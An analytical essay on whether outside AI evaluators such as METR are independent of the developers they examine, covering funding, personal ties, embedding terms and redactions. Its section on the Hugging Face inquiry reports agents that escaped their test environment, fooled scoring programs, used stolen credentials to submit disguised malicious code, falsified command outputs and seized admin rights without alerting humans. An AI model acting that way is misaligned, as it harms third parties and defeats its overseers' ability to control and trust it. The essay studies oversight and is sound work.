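Studies of New York's bias audits contain almost no information about how well auditors and clients knew each other. The evaluators of the most advanced AI models are easier to study because they disclose some of their ties to developers, and critics have looked for others. Most of the debate about these ties concerns METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a California nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems. METR separated from another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, in 2023. CNBC (2026) reports that it has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

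*Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR's statement that its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude consisted of informal pilots and that nobody should regard it as auditing. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless cited METR as his example of an embedded evaluator that could verify whether developers keep their safety commitments.

### Money and free use of models

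METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. Its funding comes mainly from donations by foundations and individuals. The British government's AI Security Institute also supports it, and the European AI Office pays it for technical help. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. CNBC compares this with $13.6 million in contributions for all of 2024.

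No developer can therefore threaten METR with the loss of a fee, which DeAngelo thought was a client's main hold over its auditor. But METR accepts a large amount of free use of developers' models, both for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. METR says Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are among the developers that provide it.

With its new funding, METR could probably pay for ordinary use of models already on sale, but only the developer can supply a model before its release. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it also received the model's raw reasoning and what it calls a "railfree" version (METR, 2026). A developer could hurt an unpaid evaluator by refusing such access next time, much as a company can hurt its auditor by switching to another. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that to be independent, an auditor must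 both refuse payment and know that an unfavourable report will not have consequences for its business.

Some evaluators think they should be paid, including Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) calls for fair compensation, following the example of larger, well-established industries. According to Stan Ventures, OpenAI's policy in 2025 was to give assessors money or subsidised computing and never to tie payment to a favourable result. This removes the most obvious incentive to favour the developer, but advisers on a fixed fee still leaned towards their clients in Moore and colleagues' laboratory study. The policy also leaves the developer free to choose a different assessor next time.

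### Late disclosure at FrontierMath

In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, without revealing that OpenAI had paid for it. Six weeks later OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems, far more than any earlier model. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper only after that announcement.

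Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said in January 2025 that its contract with OpenAI had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally promised not to train models on them, and that it was holding some problems back from OpenAI as a check.

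These facts do not prove that OpenAI misused the problems. The main danger was that the company might have seen them in advance, and readers of the original paper had no reason to ask about this. Lenient grading was a smaller concern, because a mathematical answer is right or wrong regardless of who pays for the test.

### Investors among the donors

METR's ban on taking money from AI companies does not cover people who own part of one but don't work there. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR replies that it takes nothing from AI companies or their executives.

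The most widely read version of the charge was a post on X by the writer Kevin Bass, which drew nearly five million views in September 2026. Bass argued that Anthropic shares owned by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help fund two charitable organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, and that these in turn support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* relates the claim without endorsing it.

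Moskovitz says that his foundation holds all of his Anthropic shares and that he gets no personal benefit from them. Forbes put the holding at no more than 0.8% of the company, which would be worth at most about $7.7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion.

The evidence for the rest of the chain is weaker. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares did not go to his organisation. Good Ventures' latest tax filing does not mention Anthropic, though it groups private investments under general headings. METR does not list Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures among its supporters, but the list is incomplete and ends with "many others". In 2022, however, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended grants of about $1.5 million to the Alignment Research Center, which included METR at the time.

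Two donors on METR's list have more direct ties to Anthropic's investors. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, founded Schmidt Sciences with his wife, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Anthropic named Tallinn as the lead investor and Schmidt as a participant when it announced its first large funding round in 2021. Either man may since have sold his shares or given them away. An investor might also prefer strict evaluators, because a disaster would destroy the value of the company. These gifts still give METR a reason to disclose how much each large donor gives and whether that donor has a stake in a developer.

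Critics also point out that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity Coefficient Giving. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* mentions the marriage but adds that it does not mean the Amodeis are funding METR. The marriage is relevant to METR only to the extent that Coefficient Giving funds METR's work.

### Friends and former colleagues

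The social ties are better established than the financial ones because METR has disclosed them. METR wrote in a report, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), that some of its staff had "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It also said that it worked out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosted staff from AI developers.

Many METR staff also used to work for developers. Xataka reports that Beth Barnes, its founder and chief executive, came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that Joe Benton had just arrived from Anthropic. METR has listed both Benton and Josh Engels, formerly of DeepMind, among its technical staff. Anyone evaluating a recent employer is in much the same position as the SEC accountants, who missed more errors when a former employer had audited the accounts.

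Gyges answers the question in the essay's title with an unqualified no, arguing that METR is not independent enough, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. The essay compares METR's staff with accountants, who would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic under such a rule.

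The comparison with accountancy is a fair argument for keeping particular people off particular evaluations, but it is not evidence that METR's reports have been lenient. The rule is also more practical in accountancy, where a firm can usually find another partner to replace one with a conflict. Finding a replacement is harder in a field as small as AI evaluation.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes METR's own rule on conflicts of interest. Staff write down any potential conflict and what the person concerned contributed to the assessment, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this record would have "materially less trust" in the result. METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose those that remain. The rule's weakness is that METR's own staff have to imagine the outsider's reaction, and people whose friends mostly work in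 AI may underestimate how much a friendship between an evaluator and a developer's employee would reduce an outsider's trust.

Bak-Coleman thinks the problem goes beyond METR. He traced links among AI companies, their investors, charities and members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Many of the charities belong to the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Page Hedley, who runs an organisation called Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and worked for Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if charities belonging to BP and Shell shareholders had set up the inspectors for those companies.

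Bak-Coleman's map shows that the links exist, but not how strong they are or whether they have changed any finding. A few dozen organisations that recruit from the same small profession would look closely linked on any such map. He says he is concerned with structure and public trust rather than individual conduct, and his argument is persuasive on those terms.

It is less clear which way the shared outlook would bias an evaluation. Kwak's idea of cultural capture suggests that evaluators will come to see risks as developers do. But many people in this network joined because they feared AI, and they may be more alarmed than the developers. Alarming findings can also benefit a developer, because a report that a model is dangerously capable is also publicity for its abilities.

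METR has also reviewed Anthropic's work repeatedly. Between late October 2025 and early November 2026, METR listed seven published reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, risk reports and monitoring systems. Jin and Lee found that restaurant inspectors noticed less on return visits. METR could guard against this by assigning each new report to someone who had not worked on the previous one.

### Anthropic's three tiers

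Gyges wrote before Anthropic had said what its evaluators would be allowed to do. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and internal access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remained off limits. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

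METR can publish its conclusions about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices without the company's permission. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

This is the highest of three tiers:

- In the first tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
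- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute in public.
- In the third, they get access close to an employee's, with publication rights similar to the second tier's.

The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. An evaluator that wants to move up a tier has a reason to avoid upsetting the company that decides, although it may be reasonable to make newcomers prove they can keep secrets before they see more. Anthropic could reduce that pressure by publishing its requirements for moving up in advance.

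The new terms are an improvement for METR. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that in September Anthropic could still review and edit METR's summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final text.

They address only part of Gyges's objection. METR's access, unlike a bank examiner's, still depends on an agreement with the company it examines. Six people also have to follow the work of a very large developer. The strongest protection is the right to publish, which would let METR tell outsiders about an obstruction it could not overcome.

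### Accenture's other business

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, a for-profit AI business owned by Accenture. Faculty will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's minimum averages $200 million a year, nearly 15 times the total contributions METR received in 2024, though not all of it has to go to Accenture.

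Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. It justifies this by citing the work's importance and urgency, and says that in the long term funding should come from pooled or government sources.

Accenture's other business with Anthropic may matter more than the fee. Tom's Guide reports that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Accenture makes its money by helping organisations adopt AI, so a damaging report on Claude could reduce its sales even if Anthropic didn't resent the report. This incentive differs from the rewards in the earlier theories because the evaluator would lose money without the developer doing anything.

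On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations called for stricter terms. Their open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), sets three conditions for an independent evaluator. AI companies should not own or govern it, it should have no "other significant commercial business with them", and no payment or reward should depend on what it finds. The signatories also want each company to embed several evaluators, who can say publicly where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.

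A fixed fee from Anthropic would be compatible with the letter. The joint business group is much harder to reconcile with it, unless one considers the business too small to matter. In Accenture's favour, it is a very large firm with many other clients, so in DeAngelo's theory it has more reputation to lose from a cover-up. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* adds that the deal is not exclusive and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. But if Accenture also sells those developers' products, more evaluations will bring more conflicts of the same kind.

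METR and the other nonprofits Anthropic approached planned to fund these pilots themselves. Bak-Coleman would object to the source of their money, but a donor two steps removed from Anthropic has less control over METR than a joint business has over Accenture. METR can also lose one donor without losing the others.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September that outside evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access", but the agreements OpenAI announced with four partners on 16 November offered less. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz is generally appreciative and considers the partners credible and their investigations valuable, but he says the terms do not meet Altman's commitment.

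The four organizations are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months and write two reports, one on whether training encouraged models to undermine their developers and one on whether OpenAI would notice if they did. By comparison, the METR employees and a colleague who investigated the Hugging Face attack in the summer had six days on site, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

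Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

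Requiring confirmation protects readers from rumours, but Apollo may then have to tell OpenAI what an employee said, and OpenAI might guess who said it. Employees had reason to fear being identified. In October OpenAI fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes that. Balesni said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

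Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. In her view, employees are valuable because they tell outsiders what they are missing. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not already approved.

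METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models while they train, with OpenAI's researchers as its "primary audience". That makes Goodfire partly a consultant, which helps OpenAI fix problems but gives the public less of a check on OpenAI.

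The table sets these terms beside Anthropic's:

| Developer and evaluator | Work and access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Six people with access close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; narrow redactions but no veto |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | Chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
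| Anthropic: Faculty | Tests of models, behaviour and safeguards | At an early stage, with less access and weaker publication rights than METR |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Pre-approved interviews; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI: METR | Two assessments, of alignment and monitoring | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
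| OpenAI: Transluce | Review of OpenAI's alignment tests | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | Study of models' internal workings during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish |

METR evaluated both Anthropic and OpenAI, and had more freedom at Anthropic. METR had the same donors and personal ties in both cases, so the difference comes from the developers. A reader who knew only that METR had evaluated both companies could easily give the two reports equal weight.

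### Why developers select and withhold

Developers say outsiders help them find faults they have missed. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says such testing helps protect against blind spots and validate safety claims. OpenAI also cited its commitments under the White House accord as a reason for its November agreements.

Anthropic has published its criteria for evaluators. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, it wants deep expertise, including an understanding of how a test can go wrong when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. It also wants independence, which rules out owning shares in Anthropic or depending on it financially or operationally. METR meets the last requirement less clearly than the others because it needs Anthropic's free model access for much of its research, which comes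 close to operational dependence.

These are sensible criteria, but Anthropic decides who meets them. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI goes further and in many cases approves each member of an assessor's team. In Gujarat, when factories chose their own auditors, the auditors hid most violations. A developer can benefit from the power to choose its evaluators without looking for a lenient one, because it may find that it works best with people who share its views.

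The case for secrecy is stronger. Anthropic argues that some details would help attackers and that others are trade secrets, such as how it trains its models and how much computing power it uses. It withholds the models' architecture because an evaluator may also work for a competitor, though it says it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify it. For the same reason, METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team is doing. The fear of leaks has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

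A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For instance, the way a developer rewards a model during training may be both a commercial secret and the reason the model learned to cheat. Protecting such secrets justifies removing a passage from a published report, but it is a weaker reason for deciding which employees an evaluator may talk to, since OpenAI already gives its assessors access to unreleased models and source code under confidentiality terms.

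## What private evaluators have published and how developers responded

METR's reports in 2026 were often harsher than one would expect if working closely with developers made evaluators lenient. In May it rejected the reasoning in one of Anthropic's risk reports, and in November it said that another had understated how much the company's progress was speeding up. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in November. And in August, after investigating an attack by OpenAI's agents, METR's investigators admitted that wanting to keep developers cooperative had influenced how they wrote their report.

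### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports that rate the dangers of its own models, and METR reviews some of them. In March 2026 METR reviewed a report on the danger of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had given METR an unredacted version dated 11 February and a revised version on 3 March. METR reviewed each version, listed the differences between its two reviews, and promised another update if the published report differed in ways that affected its opinion. Outsiders could see how METR's view had changed between versions, which nobody could do with Segarra's finding at the New York Fed.

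In May METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger that AI will greatly speed up the development of more powerful AI by automating research. METR wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR objected to the survey's sample size and wording, among other things. With a sample this small, even if all 16 people had answered no to a question, as many as 17% of similar staff might have answered yes (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

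METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR's next study of Anthropic found something very similar.

### The study of acceleration at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, and published their conclusions on 5 November. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the report at length, including its summary of the data. METR saw unreleased models' scores on internal tests, staff surveys, and figures for computing power, how efficiently Anthropic used it, the amount of code written, and spending on AI agents. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews.

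METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, that score had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

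METR thought that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI to do research, and it was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. The evidence for AI's contribution is harder to judge. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the most capable internal model said, in interviews and informal Slack polls, that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR, which had criticized the February survey, called such reports hard to interpret. A twelvefold gain is also difficult to reconcile with a company that was moving only about twice as fast.

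METR also found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would halt the acceleration within a year. It warned that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

METR's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report, lists reasons why the estimate might be too high or too low. It says that the index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers and that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either could make the acceleration look larger than it was. But some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index has sometimes understated how much a model's practical effects had grown. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's staff disagreed about some of this.

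Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. They may have changed their minds because the internal evidence was strong, because they came to share the outlook of the people they worked with, or both. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, did analysis, gave feedback and met frequently with METR's staff. METR considered these two the best-informed people at the company on measuring acceleration, which made them the obvious people to ask but also hard to contradict.

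### Comparison with Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's earlier public statements were more cautious. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had significantly sped up research but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that the technical document published with Claude Opus 5.5 in late September gave a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

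These figures may be closer to METR's than they look. In August Anthropic compared its research with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared recent progress with an earlier period. Suppose progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 60% of the increase. AI alone would then have made progress 1.6 times as fast, which is compatible with both of Anthropic's statements.

METR based its criticism of the August report on more than the headline number, since it had also read a private version of the report and other unpublished data. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR as saying that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." The August report had rated the risk from automated research as "low", though a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted less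 confidence in the rating than before.

Anthropic's safety policy names "dramatic acceleration" of research as a threshold. After reading the policy and her colleagues' study, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already, though this was her personal reading. An evaluator who wanted above all to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have published either judgement, especially in the month when the company planned to go public.

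The share sale also complicates the matter because some investors will be pleased to hear from an independent source that a company's technology is improving twice as fast as before, even though the finding is alarming for safety. METR's statement that Anthropic had understated the acceleration is better evidence of independence than the estimate itself, because it questions the company's candour.

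### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under the terms of the study, Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the removed material. METR could also publish its overall conclusions about risk.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the hidden evidence was open to several plausible interpretations. The public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thought ideal.

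Companies have allowed more disclosure than this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of the risks from AI agents used inside them. METR stated in the report that, apart from redactions noted in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The November study's subject was more sensitive, because a description of what makes research faster would help a competitor.

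Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, said the details were redacted because they were commercially sensitive and might help other companies accelerate too, which would worsen the risk that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, although he thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised a report in the coming weeks with Anthropic's own analysis, its position under the safety policy and new safety measures.

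McCandlish's argument is reasonable, but outsiders can't tell from it whether a particular passage would have helped a competitor or only embarrassed Anthropic. A third party with no stake in either company could read the full report and judge. Mowshowitz, following a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, wants Congress to subpoena the report.

The study began before Anthropic agreed to let six METR employees work inside the company with only narrow redactions, and McCandlish described the two projects as separate. The November redactions are therefore weak evidence of how the newer terms will work.

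### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Some escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, together with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to study how the agents had behaved.

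METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reflected poorly on OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended. They looked for ways to fool the scoring program and hoped to learn from Hugging Face how it worked. Agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. The investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

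The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. In their first report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, so OpenAI invited them back for two more days. In their second report, they pointed out that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them again. They received a fuller set of 1,196 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning only on this third visit. Until then they had worked with about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion.

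The investigators checked whether the larger set was complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and trying to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the board's activity. An evaluator can use such checks to catch a developer that hands over a selective sample, at least if a second record exists. Here OpenAI supplied both records, because the investigators could request data but not search its systems themselves.

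### AI agents as analysts

The transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators relied on AI agents to find patterns and select passages. For this they used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own models. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack.

The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because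 other agents had approved the action.

The investigators noticed no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they could not rule it out. They thought that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, but that nobody could have done the work in six days without AI.

This mainly affects competence, in DeAngelo's sense of the chance of finding a problem, because the investigators relied partly on a tool they knew to be unreliable. It also affects independence, because the developer under investigation supplied the tool and the time to use it. Anyone repeating the analysis could use another company's model to check whether it selects the same passages.

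### What the investigators could not establish

In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the recorded output of commands. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler tampering. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board's contents, agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that held it. They might have deleted or altered messages, though the investigators thought this was unlikely to have made much difference.

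The investigators could not query the main model behind the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. A month earlier, METR had called for outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and examine their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

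The agreed scope excluded other subjects, so the report is much more informative about the agents than about OpenAI, which ran them. The inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July and addressed seven questions, including one OpenAI had added about whether the exercises themselves had contributed to the agents' behaviour. It did not examine how training had produced that behaviour, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and had continued to compromise its systems after 13 July, but the inquiry did not cover these events either.

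### How OpenAI influenced the report

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, so the authors paraphrased some of the others. They stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

OpenAI also commented on the draft, and in response the authors corrected errors and changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. In a footnote, they explained that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. They wrote that these concerns "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive claims.

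This is the most direct evidence that a close relationship can soften what AI evaluators publish. The authors wanted developers to keep inviting investigators, much as the examiner at Goldman Sachs worried that pressing too hard would discourage the bank from disclosing its deals. The influence did not require a fee or a friendship, and the authors did not accuse OpenAI of threatening them. Disclosing the influence helps readers allow for it, but they can't tell how large it was. Comparing the three versions of the report would show what changed between visits, but not what the authors chose to leave out of the first.

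Cotra was blunter in her own essay, first published on Planned Obsolescence, where she called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. The joint report thanks OpenAI's staff and says the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". Personal essays are usually less restrained than joint reports, so the contrast proves little, but her essay shows that the inquiry did not stop her from expressing alarm in public.

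On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticized OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, required by law if developers did not offer it.

OpenAI published its own findings on the same day. Its report is 37 pages long and the outside one is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the outside assessment informed its own analysis, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models circumvented its controls and acted against the goals of their tasks. OpenAI evidently considered the investigators competent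 enough to rely on their work. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out, so their assessment does not verify it.

### The dispute over editorial control

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. One of them said that the measures under discussion to prevent leaks included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

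Both companies disputed the description. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with before. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Reuters had also seen a type of contract already in use that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

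A company's right to redact a report can let it withhold as much as a right to approve the report would, if the contract defines "confidential" to cover everything an evaluator learns inside the company. Anthropic's redactions in November were extensive, but the company could not hide the main finding because METR had the right to publish its conclusions.

One source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October, and a week later the company announced METR's new terms. In the meantime, more than 200 researchers had signed the evaluators' letter calling for independent control of findings. The public pressure may have strengthened METR's bargaining position, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

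### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI says it fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Balesni and Korbak, say it fired them because of their contact with outside evaluators. In a post quoted by CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to the dismissed employees or to third parties.

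The two accounts could both be true. An employee could break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something, which OpenAI might call a leak and the employee might call cooperation. Judging between the accounts would require information that is not public: what the employees shared, whether the evaluators already had permission to see it, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches that did not involve evaluators.

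The dismissals could reduce what evaluators learn even if OpenAI was within its rights. Nine OpenAI researchers had spoken to the Hugging Face investigators in some depth, and the investigators described many of them as forthcoming. Other employees may be more guarded if they think talking to an evaluator could get them fired. A written rule on what staff may tell evaluators would reduce that fear without revealing the company's secrets.

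### Accommodation or resistance

Braithwaite's motivational postures fit some of these responses better than others:

| Developer's response | Posture | Where the label strains |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic opened its data to METR and accepted many of its November conclusions | Accommodation | McCandlish said many of them matched his own |
| Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative | Neither | METR had agreed to the terms, but the public could no longer check its reasoning |
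| OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators more time and data when they found gaps | Accommodation | Its own conduct remained largely out of scope |
| Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly sought control over publication | Resistance | They were negotiating in private over inspections that had not begun |
| OpenAI dismissed three employees | Neither, on the public evidence | It would be resistance if Balesni and Korbak are right about the reason |

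The postures describe how people respond to an authority they cannot send away. A nursing home director who disliked her inspectors had to argue with them, obey them or avoid them. A developer can decline to invite an evaluator back, so it has less need to resist openly. Accommodation is also easier when the evaluator has no standard to enforce. Anthropic could welcome METR's conclusions without having to act on them. A better test will be whether the report McCandlish promised corrects the August account, and whether Anthropic changes its safeguards as a result.

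### Why critical reports do not rule out capture

METR's reports contain too many unwelcome findings to be called a whitewash, but a captured evaluator could also publish criticism while avoiding whatever would hurt the developer most. Outsiders have not seen most of the evidence that mattered in November, so they cannot tell whether METR described it accurately, too mildly or too harshly.

Developers also influenced which questions METR asked. OpenAI agreed to an inquiry into its agents' behaviour that left out the quality of its safeguards. Anthropic started the discussions that led to the acceleration study, which examined how fast Anthropic's research was moving but not whether it should move that fast. METR may have answered both sets of questions honestly, but even a strict evaluator that depends on a developer for access can miss the worst problem if the permitted questions don't cover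 it.

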